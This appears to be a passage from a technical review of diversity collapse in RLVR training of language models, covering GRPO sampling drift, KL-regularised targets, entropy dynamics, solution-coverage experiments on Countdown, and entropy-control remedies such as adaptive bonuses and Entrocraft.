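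Even when the expected change in each answer's probability is zero, random sampling can shift the probabilities. Suppose a policy gives answer A 75% of the time and answer B 25%, both correct, and training uses the raw reward with no baseline. Each sample then raises the probability of the answer it contains. In a batch of eight, there is a 10% chance of drawing no Bs, which makes A more likely. Batches with extra Bs make B more likely, and on average the changes cancel. But once an answer becomes very rare, it is seldom sampled, so training rarely raises its probability again. Similarly, genetic drift can cause a gene variant to take over a small population even if it is no better than the alternatives.

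Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn is returned with more balls of the same colour. The classic urn has the same feedback, but it usually settles at a random mixture of colours because each added ball matters less as the urn fills. Updates with a constant learning rate don't shrink in this way, so the model can drift all the way to a single answer.

GRPO is less exposed to pure drift, since a group of entirely correct rollouts produces no update. At 99% accuracy, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain a failure. But in those groups, the correct rollouts all get the same positive advantage, so whichever answer is overrepresented gains most. Starting with equal probabilities doesn't prevent this for long, because samples rarely split evenly. If three correct answers are equally likely, nine correct rollouts divide equally among them only 8.5% of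 the time. When Lochab and colleagues started a small simulated policy with equal probabilities on its correct answers, GRPO amplified whichever one got ahead by chance, and the policy collapsed onto a single arbitrary answer.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes further training on solved problems as overtraining, because it no longer adds to what the model can solve but still concentrates probability on the answers that sampling favours. In its experiments, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks when updates were restricted to problems with no observed success. This result fits the overtraining explanation, but the restriction also gives hard problems a larger share of the training, which could raise pass@256 by itself.

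### Why a rare solution is hard to recover

The expected update toward a rare correct answer is small because its probability is low and because accuracy is usually high by the time it has become rare. Suppose a policy solves a problem 99% of the time and uses a particular correct solution in 0.1% of rollouts. With groups of 16, that solution appears in 1.6% of groups. GRPO reinforces the solution only if the same group also contains at least one failure. Both occur in about one group in 450. If a run visits the problem eight times, as in the ModeBench experiments, the chance that GRPO ever reinforces the solution is under 2%.

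d'Aliberti and colleagues prove the same point for solution modes. As a mode becomes rare, both its chance of appearing and its expected contribution to the gradient approach zero. Lochab and colleagues place the danger zone well below a probability of $1/K$ for groups of size $K$ and call the loss irreversible. "Very slow to reverse" would be more accurate, since a solution with any probability left will turn up eventually if training goes on long enough. Training on other problems can also make it more likely again.

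They also argue that a correct answer always loses probability when it is missing from a group. That isn't quite right, as the account in Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, makes clear. They distinguish moderate sharpening, in which no correct mode loses probability, from over-sharpening, in which at least one does. To see which will happen, they work out the policy that would be optimal if training saw only one group of $G$ rollouts, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$:

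$$\hat{\pi}(i) = \frac{1}{Z'}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{N_i A_i}{\beta G}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)$ is the probability of mode $i$ before the update, $N_i$ is the number of times mode $i$ appears in the group, and $Z'$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A single gradient step goes only part of the way to $\hat{\pi}$. For a missing mode, $N_i$ is zero and the exponential is 1, so its probability is divided by $Z'$, which lowers it if $Z'$ is above 1 and raises it if $Z'$ is below 1.

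The three-answer example shows both cases. The rare correct answer is missing from each of these groups of eight, and $\beta$ is 1 to keep the numbers readable:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities (common, rare, wrong) | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Rollouts in the group (common, rare, wrong) | 3, 0, 5 | 7, 0, 1 |
| $Z'$ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Rare answer's new probability | 0.105 | 0.078 |

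Early on, the update takes so much probability from the common wrong answer that every other answer gains, including the rare correct answer missing from the group. Later, the wrong answer has little probability left to lose, and the common correct answer grows at the expense of the rare one. In general, Fan and colleagues show that $Z'$ exceeds 1 once every correct mode in the group is more likely than every wrong mode in it. Missing correct solutions are therefore most at risk of losing probability on problems that the policy already solves well.

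They attribute over-sharpening to small batches, because the true KL-regularised optimum (below) raises the probability of every correct mode. But batch size seems to be only part of the problem. In their formula, $N_i/G$ approaches the mode's own probability $p_i$ as the number of rollouts $G$ grows, so a common mode still gets a larger exponential than a rare one. The same factor $p_i$ appears in the logit derivation.

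In their simulation, a small classifier received inputs representing Persian cats and earned a reward for either of two labels, "Cat" or "Persian". In every setting, it ended up using only one label, and early sampling noise determined which. Larger groups only delayed this collapse. It was fastest with raw rewards and slowest with normalised advantages, as in GRPO. Momentum and AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, usually sped it up because both carry early imbalances into later steps.

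### How narrowing can spread to related problems

So far each problem has had its own logits, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. If training raises the score of method $o$ on problem $q$, the score of method $o'$ on another problem $q'$ changes, for a small step, in proportion to

$$\nabla_\theta f(q, o)^\top\, \nabla_\theta f(q', o')$$

where $f$ is the logit of a method on a given problem. Fan and colleagues call this effect semantic coupling. They assume that these products are never negative for related problems, and that an update for one method raises that method's score more than any other's. Under those assumptions, practising algebra on one equation raises the scores of both algebra and factoring on a similar equation, but algebra's score can rise by more. Since probabilities must add up to one, factoring can then become less likely on a problem the model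 hasn't trained on.

The theory is plausible and would explain how a model could lose variety on held-out problems, but there is little direct evidence for it. Fan and colleagues trained their classifier on Persian inputs and tracked its accuracy on Siamese ones. Accuracy fell, and faster when the two kinds of input were more alike. This shows that updates on some inputs also affect similar ones. But the label "Siamese" was wrong for Persian inputs, so training directly lowered its probability whenever the classifier chose it. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the case in the theory, where an alternative method is correct on both problems and becomes less likely only because it was missing from the batch.

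The simulation also complicates the advice on group size. Larger groups delayed collapse on the training input but worsened the loss on the related input. Whether language models behave this way is an open question that a four-feature classifier can't settle.

### The mixture that a KL penalty aims for

The KL penalty changes the picture, because it gives the objective a preference among correct answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that maximising reward alone turns a language model into a degenerate distribution, meaning one that has lost nearly all its variety. (When several answers tie for the highest reward, a varied optimum also exists, though training may not find it.) With the penalty, the objective is

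$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Define a target distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms turns it into $\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. In the Bayesian reading, the reference model supplies the prior and the reward acts as evidence.

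GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine what this target looks like. The normalising constant cancels when comparing two answers, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential is 1, so the target keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. In the three-answer example, the two correct answers stay at 3 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target gives them almost exactly 75% and 25%, and gives the wrong answer less than 0.01%. This leaves much more variety among correct answers than the last row of the earlier table. But the penalty doesn't make the rarer correct answer more common relative to the other, so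 if one is a thousand times as likely as the other under the reference model, it is still a thousand times as likely under the target.

When two answers have different rewards, a small $\beta$ greatly magnifies the effect of the gap on the ratio of their probabilities in the target distribution. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, at $\beta = 0.01$, and by $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$, at $\beta = 0.001$, the value that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. A low-probability answer can therefore become more likely than a common one if its reward is higher and $\beta$ is small enough. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the better answer has the lower reference probability. The two answers are equally likely in the target at $\beta \approx 0.132$, and the better one is more likely at any smaller value.

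A pure 0/1 verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, but some runs add a small bonus for short answers or good formatting. With $\beta = 0.001$, a bonus of 0.01 is enough to produce the factor of 22,000.

Differences in reliability can also favour one method, by an amount that depends on what the policy can learn. Suppose again that algebra succeeds 90% of the time and geometry 80%, and that the reference model uses them equally often. If the policy can learn to carry out both without mistakes, the target keeps only their correct answers, so the ratio of algebra to geometry is 0.9 to 0.8, which is nearly even. If the policy can change how often it chooses each method but can't get better at either, each method's expected reward is its success rate, and at $\beta = 0.01$ the optimum prefers algebra by 22,000 to 1. Real training is presumably somewhere between these two cases.

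### A narrow target or a narrowing path

A policy can therefore lose variety because the objective's optimum is narrow, or because training moves the policy away from a varied optimum. The title of the paper by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests the first cause. But for RLVR with equal rewards, their formula implies that the optimum is narrow among correct answers only if the reference model already was.

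In their own language-model experiment, the collapse seems to come more from the course of training than from the objective's target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for each. With the ordinary KL penalty at several strengths, all but one run collapsed to a single number. Most settled on "1", which the base model preferred, and the others evidently settled on "2". The target keeps the base model's preference for "1", so it can't explain a policy that writes only "2". Those runs must have drifted to a policy that scores lower on the objective than a mixture of the two.

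A KL penalty can fail to prevent this because its pull on a rare answer is also weak. The penalty's contribution to the gradient for logit $i$ is

$$-\beta\, p_i \left(\log\frac{p_i}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)} - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

which contains the same factor $p_i$. Suppose the rare answer in the example has fallen from 10% to 0.1%, with nearly all the remaining probability on the common one. At $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty raises the rare answer's logit by about 0.000006 per unit of learning rate, compared with the 0.06 that the reward provided at the start. In theory the policy returns to the target eventually, but a training run may end long before that.

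KL regularisation does not guarantee that a policy will avoid collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every action some probability, so does the KL-regularised optimum, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. This doesn't follow, because a probability can be above zero and still be negligible, such as $10^{-43}$, and because the proof concerns only the optimum, which training may never reach.

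The ratio formula helps tell these causes apart. It predicts that the ratio between two correct solution modes in the trained policy will equal their ratio in the reference model multiplied by $\exp(\Delta R/\beta)$, where $\Delta R$ is any difference in their rewards. If the observed ratio roughly matches this prediction, the target itself is narrow, and the remedy is to change the rewards, $\beta$ or the reference model. If the trained policy is far more lopsided than predicted, the path is the cause, and changes to the updates, the sampling or the length of the run are more likely to help. In runs with equal rewards and no KL penalty, every division of probability among correct answers scores equally under the objective, so the path alone determines which answers survive.

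## Spotting a loss of diversity during training

Reward keeps rising while one correct method displaces the others, so the reward curve doesn't reveal the loss of diversity. Most teams also plot token entropy, but it can rise while methods disappear, so detecting the loss requires at least one other metric computed from the solutions themselves.

### What an entropy curve shows

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that accuracy $R$ and token entropy $H$ followed a simple curve in runs that did nothing to hold entropy up:

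$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, for example, accuracy is 26% at an entropy of 1, 47% at 0.5 and 60% at zero. Accuracy can't exceed $b - a$, because entropy can't fall below zero. In principle, a team could fit the curve early in a run to estimate where accuracy will level off.

Cui and colleagues also explained why entropy falls. If an update changes the raw score of token $i$ by $\Delta z_i$, then for a small step

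$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{i \sim p}\left(\log p_i,\ \Delta z_i\right)$$

The covariance is positive when the tokens that gain score are mostly those that were already likely. Under the policy gradient, $\Delta z_i$ is proportional to $p_i A_i$, as in the previous section, so entropy falls when likely tokens also have high advantages, as they normally do when the policy is usually right.

The three-answer example from the previous section shows both directions, with a learning rate of 1:

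| | Early in training | Late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities (common correct, rare correct, wrong) | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Changes in raw score | +0.18, +0.06, −0.24 | +0.08, +0.01, −0.09 |
| Covariance | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| Entropy before and after the step | 0.90 → 0.96 | 0.64 → 0.60 |
| PCMD before and after the step | 0.38 → 0.35 | 0.20 → 0.19 |

Early on, the most likely answer is wrong, so lowering its probability makes the distribution more even and raises entropy, even though the correct answers become less varied in the same step. According to *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), rewarding a single token raises entropy if the token's probability is below $e^{-H}$ and lowers entropy if it is above. This threshold is 0.41 in the early column, so rewarding the common correct answer at 0.30 raises entropy.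 In the late column the threshold is 0.53, so rewarding the same answer at 0.80 lowers entropy.

A later paper, *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025), derives the same formula, but only approximately, for a learning rate that shrinks exponentially and a final policy that earns full reward on average. Few real runs meet those conditions. The formula's fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy, since any two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off together will lie near some smooth curve.

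The covariance account has mixed support. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the covariance and the measured change in entropy from one training step to the next. It suggests this is because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, whereas real runs use other optimisers. Some versions of the theory, including the one in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), also assume that an update to one token's score barely affects other tokens' scores, which is doubtful when all tokens share parameters.

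*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a much better match. Across 44 intervals between neighbouring checkpoints, from 11 runs, a covariance estimate correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change 42 times, and its median error for the size of the change was 12.7%. Step-to-step noise may partly average out between checkpoints, which would help explain why the two results differ. The paper also found that the covariance was very unevenly spread across tokens, so a small set of tokens can change the overall entropy. In failed contexts, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70–99% of the positive covariance, against 5–18% in successful ones, although for one method, ties expanded that "1%" to more than half the tokens.

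Changes in writing style also affect entropy. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) attributes a jump in one model's entropy to the model learning to write more calculation and less explanation, because its calculation tokens were less predictable than its prose. A sharp fall in entropy is still a good reason to inspect the rollouts, but a flat or rising curve is poor evidence that the model has kept its variety of strategies.

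### Coverage can fall while accuracy climbs

Countdown allows a direct check, since its full set of solutions is known. Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B on it with PPO, using one rollout per prompt and no KL penalty. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and drew 320 answers from each for 150 held-out problems:

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@64 | Solution coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.097 |
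| 25 | 0.005 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| 50 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.337 |
| 75 | 0.129 | 0.482 | 0.283 |
| 150 | 0.323 | 0.441 | 0.152 |
| 275 | 0.285 | 0.376 | 0.111 |

Coverage more than tripled by step 50 and then fell by two thirds. Part of the early rise came from the model learning the answer format. Fewer than 3% of the untrained model's answers were in a valid format, and a solution that the checker can't read doesn't count. Format explains much less of the later fall, since the share of readable answers rose from 24% at step 50 to 29% at step 275.

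Coverage fell even on problems that the model could still solve. On the 58 problems it solved at both step 50 and step 275, pass@1 rose from 0.117 to 0.737 while coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286. The model solved another 33 problems only at step 50, and none only at step 275. At step 275, it still solved none of the 33 when given 2,048 attempts at each. However, in the main test the step-275 model produced no readable answers to those 33 problems, so a format failure may be part of the cause.

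Pass@1 kept improving steadily until step 150, a hundred steps after coverage peaked. Pass@64 began to fall at the same time as coverage and takes far fewer resources to measure, which makes it a useful warning in this run.

Zhou and Li found the same pattern in a public GRPO run on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Between steps 25 and 450, pass@1 rose from 0.121 to 0.429 and coverage fell from 0.467 to 0.268. They also tracked how many of the possible openings appeared among correct answers, where an opening is the first number and the first operator. On a separate set of 300 problems, this measure fell first:

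| Training step | pass@1 | pass@64 | Solution coverage | Opening coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.142 | 0.703 | 0.358 | 0.766 |
| 50 | 0.181 | 0.710 | 0.384 | 0.735 |
| 100 | 0.321 | 0.700 | 0.385 | 0.637 |
| 150 | 0.450 | 0.657 | 0.304 | 0.540 |
| 450 | 0.516 | 0.663 | 0.258 | 0.473 |

At step 100, pass@64 and solution coverage were close to their starting values, but opening coverage had already fallen by a sixth.

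### The model stops starting some solutions

A solution can disappear because the model no longer begins it, or because the model begins it and then makes mistakes. Zhou and Li call these access and execution. For an opening $b$ on problem $x$,

$$\pi(\text{solve through } b \mid x) = \underbrace{\pi(b \mid x)}_{\text{access}} \times \underbrace{\pi(\text{valid completion} \mid x, b)}_{\text{execution}}$$

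To see which factor had changed, they took 1,530 valid solutions written by a program and measured how likely each token was under an early and a late PPO checkpoint. The average log-probability fell by 4.50 for tokens before the first operator, which divides a token's probability by about 90. It fell by 0.28 for tokens after the operator, a factor of 1.3. The fall in log-probability was 16 times larger before the first operator than after it, and 11 times larger in the GRPO run.

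These ratios are per token, and the opening is only about two tokens long. The contrast is smaller in total log-probability, where the PPO opening lost 8.5 units and the rest of the solution lost 3.1. Some of the change may also reflect layout, because the program's text was already unlikely under the early checkpoint.

A second test avoids relying on likelihoods alone. Zhou and Li chose up to two openings per problem, wrote the first number and operator into the model's answer (for example, "Let me try: 4 *") and let the model continue. The table gives the share of continuations that reached a valid solution through the chosen opening:

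| Text supplied | Step 50 | Step 275 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| First number and operator | 0.113 | 0.212 |
| Complete first calculation | 0.102 | 0.276 |

The jump from 0.018 to 0.212 is partly due to the design, since supplying an opening makes the model use it. Comparing the late model with chance and with the step-50 model is more informative. Once the opening is fixed, about 7% of the possible ways to finish the arithmetic reach the target, so the late model did three times better than picking one at random. It also did better than the step-50 model with the same openings, which shows that it had become better at finishing solutions it now rarely started.

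The result holds even for some openings that had vanished. Of the openings with at least a 5% share at step 50, 28 never appeared in 320 late answers. When the researchers supplied them, the late model succeeded 53% of the time, about as often as the earlier one. A broader set of 276 unused openings succeeded only 8.7% of the time, so solutions that were rare to begin with may be hard to recover. Supplying an opening doesn't necessarily raise overall accuracy. In the late GRPO model, it raised success through the chosen opening from 0.104 to 0.188 but lowered overall accuracy from 0.434 to 0.354.

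The first few steps have so much influence because when the policy stops choosing an opening, every solution that begins with it disappears from the training data. The update for an opening is also proportional to how often the policy uses it, so common openings are favoured by the same feedback that favours common answers. This feedback seems to affect execution less, presumably because arithmetic practised after one opening also helps after another.

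### Trying to get the openings back

If the late model can still complete the missing solutions, changing only its early choices should recover some of them. Zhou and Li tested several changes to the step-275 PPO model on 100 problems, with 64 answers each:

| Change | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Ask for a different method | 0.282 | 0.125 |
| Force a different first operator | 0.286 | 0.104 |
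| Raise temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.127 |
| Average layers 20–28 with their step-50 weights | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Draw half the answers from the step-50 model | 0.161 | 0.211 |

Blending the late layers raised coverage by 37% without measurably reducing accuracy (the apparent gain in pass@1 is within the margin of error). It recovered only part of the lost variety, and it required a saved early checkpoint. Drawing from both checkpoints recovered more variety but greatly reduced accuracy.

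Raising the sampling temperature helped little, even at extreme settings. In a wider sweep, the late model's best coverage was 0.194, well below the 0.337 at step 50. A team therefore can't assume that a narrow policy will become diverse again when users sample it at a higher temperature.

### The same signs in ordinary mathematics

Most mathematics problems have no complete list of solutions, so Zhou and Li used the variety of first calculations as a proxy for the variety of openings. They compared the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning (SimpleRL) on six benchmarks. After training, the entropy of the first calculation was 30% lower in the 7-billion-parameter model and 41% lower in the 14-billion-parameter model, while pass@64 barely changed in either.

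A model can stop using a solution method during training without any drop in pass@64. In one school mathematics problem, a baker planned to make twice as many cookies as last year, made 15 more than planned, dropped 5 and had 110 left. The task is to find last year's number. The 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct answers. The trained model never did so in 64 attempts, 53 of which set up the same algebraic equation. Both models had a perfect pass@64 on this problem.

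Other training histories produced less narrowing. In the Allen Institute's 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 series, the final reinforcement learning stage raised pass@1 from 0.508 to 0.613 and lowered first-calculation entropy only from 1.27 to 1.14. That model had already been fine-tuned on worked solutions and trained on preferences. The comparison with SimpleRL can't show why OLMo-3 narrowed less, since the models, data and training recipes all differ.

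Supervised training on up to four solutions per Countdown problem also kept coverage high, at 0.709 against 0.268 for the late GRPO model. The supervised model was less accurate, with a pass@1 of 0.333 against 0.429. When Zhou and Li continued training it with GRPO, its entropy fell to only 0.085, which suggests that starting with a diverse policy doesn't stop it from becoming concentrated again.

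### Sudden drops late in training

Narrowing is usually gradual, but Huang and colleagues report runs in which accuracy improved for a long time and then fell abruptly. They saw this with Qwen and Phi models under five recipes: GRPO, DAPO, GSPO (a relative of GRPO that clips probability ratios for whole answers), and GRPO with either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. Jensen–Shannon is a more symmetric measure of the distance between two distributions than KL. They argue that the model loses strategies until it has too few to sustain its accuracy.

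Their definition of a strategy comes from the updates rather than from the mathematics. Let $U_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ be the direction that makes answer $y_i$ more likely. An update on answer $j$ then changes the log-probability of answer $i$ by roughly

$$\alpha A_j K_{ij}, \qquad K_{ij} = U_i^\top U_j$$

Two answers are neighbours if $K_{ij}$ is positive and updates on every other sampled answer affect them almost equally. A strategy is a set of answers that all have the same neighbours, so training tends to reinforce or suppress the answers in a strategy together.

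To connect this with ordinary solution methods, Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro sort correct answers to MATH-500 problems by method. Answers with the same method were much more strongly coupled than answers with different methods. But answers with the same method probably shared more wording, which affects gradients too, so the test doesn't show that coupling depends on the method itself.

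### Does the theory explain the drops?

The explanation rests on two theorems. The first states that, while accuracy stays above zero and below 100%, training will very probably put nearly all the probability for a given problem on one strategy. This should happen within a number of steps much smaller than the length of an answer in tokens. The proof needs several assumptions that are hard to accept:

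- **No ties.** Every strategy must have a different average advantage. With a 0/1 verifier, two methods that always work have the same advantage under GRPO, and this is exactly the case in which diversity is at stake. If the best strategies tie, the proof no longer forces the policy to choose one.
- **Dense gradients.** For any answer to another problem, some answer to the current problem must have almost the same gradient. The argument is that there are nearly infinitely many answers. But a set can be infinite and still have wide gaps, as the whole numbers do.
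- **A strong pull.** The proof shows that a certain average push towards concentration is positive, then treats it as growing with the square of the answer length. A positive quantity can be far smaller than that, and the concentration would then take much longer.

The second theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies across a test set of $N$ problems:

$$|S| \geq c\, m\, N^{P - \gamma}$$

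Here $P$ is accuracy, $m$ is the smallest number of strategies that any problem had at the start, and $\gamma$ is the chance that a strategy for one problem produces the right answer to another. The factor $c$ depends on how rare the rarest initial strategy was, and $c\,m$ is always less than 2.

This bound is too weak to explain the drops. AIME 2026 has 30 problems, and the best of the ordinary recipes reached 43% on it with Qwen3-4B. Even with $\gamma = 0$, the minimum number of strategies the bound requires for the whole test is below 9, while a model with one strategy per problem has 30. The theorem therefore allows a policy to narrow to one strategy per problem and stay accurate.

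The two proofs are also inconsistent about how fast the policy moves. In the second, the log-probability of every answer changes by only about the learning rate times the answer length during the relevant window. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and answers of up to 8,192 tokens, that is at most about 0.008. A strategy that began with a quarter of the probability would still have about a quarter, whereas in the first theorem one strategy takes over in the same window. Other work provides good evidence that RLVR concentrates probability, but these theorems don't establish that concentration causes accuracy to collapse.

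### An alarm based on gradients

Huang and colleagues also propose a warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI). Computing $U_i$ for every rollout would take too much memory, so they use $v_i$, the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the model's raw token scores:

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\left\| \sum_{i=1}^{G} v_i \right\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} \|v_i\|^2}$$

MEI is about 1 when the $v_i$ point in unrelated directions and equals the group size $G$ when they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, which is three standard deviations above the normal value for two Qwen models before reinforcement learning.

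That threshold is very sensitive. For 16 vectors of equal length, MEI is 1 plus 15 times their average cosine similarity, so an average of just 0.0009 is enough to cross it. Crossing it shows that the rollouts are slightly more aligned than before training, but they may still use several strategies.

MEI responds to how certain the model is, whether about strategy or wording, so it can miss a loss of strategy diversity. Suppose 16 rollouts use the same strategy and differ only in whether they write "thus" or "so", with equal probability. The two choices have opposite gradients, and MEI averages exactly 1, the value expected when nothing is wrong. If the model instead writes "thus" 99% of the time, all 16 rollouts match in 85% of groups, and MEI in those groups is 16.

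In the GRPO run that Huang and colleagues show in detail, MEI crossed the threshold early, then surged shortly before accuracy fell. This order is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because many quantities drift during training and would also cross a sensitive threshold before a late failure. The link between concentration and collapse didn't hold on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. They attribute this to each question having only four possible answers, which breaks a condition of the second theorem.

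Accuracy can also crash when answers grow until they hit the length limit, because many then end before giving a result and count as wrong. Huang and colleagues capped answers at between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, so truncation is worth checking for in their runs.

The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, provides some evidence from an intervention. It kept MEI low and accuracy stable, but it changes both the prompts and the training objective, so something other than preserved strategies could explain the result. A stronger test would restart several runs from just before accuracy drops and change only the mix of strategies. Judging whether MEI works as an alarm would also require testing it on new runs and counting how often it goes off when no drop follows.

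Huang and colleagues report from tests with prompts that alternative strategies become increasingly inaccessible during training. The Countdown results suggest some caution in interpreting this finding. Asking the model from late in training for another method barely helped, but supplying an opening often did, so a model may still have a strategy that a prompt can't bring out.

### What to plot

Accuracy, token entropy, answer length, and the shares of truncated and unreadable answers take little compute to measure and are worth recording at every step. The variety of first steps among correct rollouts takes only a little more compute and may fall before pass@k does. The baseline should be the first checkpoint that reliably follows the answer format, since earlier ones make variety look artificially low.

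Fuller tests are better run at intervals, because they can require more sampling than training itself. In the PPO experiment, each coverage measurement took 48,000 answers, while the whole training run took roughly 44,000 rollouts. A smaller fixed set of problems is enough for routine monitoring, and the larger test can be kept for checkpoints where the low-compute curves change direction. Saving those checkpoints also makes it possible to blend them later.

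| Signal | Cost | What it detects | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | Almost nothing | Falling accuracy | Lost strategies while accuracy rises |
| pass@k at large $k$ | Many answers per problem | Problems the model can no longer solve | Lost methods on problems it still solves |
| Token entropy | Almost nothing | A policy becoming certain of its next tokens | Lost strategies when wording or wrong answers stay varied |
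| Truncated and unreadable answers | Almost nothing | Length and format failures behind a sudden drop | Any change in strategy |
| Variety of first steps in correct answers | A parser, or a judge model for free-form text | Openings that the policy has stopped using | Differences that appear later in a solution |
| PCMD or number of strategies | A verifier with modes, or a judge model, and enough correct answers | Correct answers becoming more alike | Rare strategies, especially with PCMD |
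| Solution coverage | A full list of solutions and hundreds of answers per problem | Specific solutions that have disappeared | Nothing on the list if sampling is sufficient, but it is unavailable for most tasks |
| Supplied openings | Known alternative openings and extra answers | Whether the model can still finish a solution it no longer starts | Strategies that nobody thought to supply |
| MEI | Gradients with respect to token scores | Rollouts with increasingly similar gradients | A single strategy with varied wording, and the cause of any alarm |

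## Slowing the loss with entropy, clipping and divergence penalties

If training narrows a policy, a team can restrain the update without changing the task reward. It can add an entropy bonus, limit how far token probabilities move, give correct rollouts less weight, or penalise distance from the base model. These methods are all easy to add to GRPO, but they don't distinguish a new strategy from a new phrasing, so what an experiment shows depends on whether it measured entropy, pass@k or strategies.

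### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds the average token entropy $\bar{H}$ to the training objective:

$$J_{\text{bonus}}(\theta) = J(\theta) + c\,\bar{H}(\pi_\theta)$$

The result depends heavily on the coefficient $c$. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models, values of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely changed entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy steady but gave no better accuracy than other methods. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, by Jin, Gao and colleagues, reports that for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.001 slowed the fall in entropy and 0.002 made it climb continuously later in training.

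An entropy bonus is also a poor way to get more strategies in long answers. Suppose a 2,000-token rollout contains one real choice, between algebra at 90% and geometry at 10%. Making the two equally likely adds 0.37 nats to the rollout's total entropy. The policy can add far more at the routine positions. If it was certain of every routine token and now gives 0.1% in total to a thousand unsuitable ones, entropy rises by about 0.015 nats per position, or 30 over the rollout. About 86% of rollouts then contain at least one unsuitable token. The reward for correct answers opposes this only when those tokens lead to wrong answers, so harmless changes of wording are the easiest way to increase the bonus.

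### Holding entropy at a target

An adaptive entropy bonus removes the need to guess the coefficient. The bonus applies only while entropy is below a threshold, and its coefficient rises by a fixed amount after each step below the threshold and falls after each step above it. Jin and colleagues set the threshold to the model's entropy before training, 0.366, and reached 34.0% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 31.4% for plain GRPO, so a policy can improve without its entropy collapsing.

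Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, control entropy by choosing which rollouts to train on. Their method, Entrocraft, compares the batch's entropy with a target range:

- **Below the range**, it drops rollouts with positive advantages, because reinforcing answers that are already likely sharpens the policy.
- **Above the range**, it drops rollouts with negative advantages.
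- **Inside the range**, it keeps everything.

With Qwen3-4B-Base, Entrocraft raised GRPO's accuracy, averaged over 32 answers, from 75.3% to 79.0% on MATH-500 and from 57.4% to 65.0% on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems. An entropy bonus and two clipping methods each gained at most 1.5 points on MATH-500 and nothing on AMC. When added to GSPO instead of GRPO, Entrocraft gained 3.1 points on MATH-500 but lost 1.6 on AMC.

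In long runs with a fixed entropy target of 0.5, entropy began to swing sharply after about 200,000 training samples, and accuracy dropped. With a target range that fell linearly from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, training remained stable past 400,000 samples. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the instability to the shortage of wrong answers late in training. If seven of eight rollouts are correct, dropping the correct ones leaves only one to learn from. Entrocraft also filters rollouts only by the sign of their advantage, so a step meant to restore exploration discards a rare correct method along with the common ones.

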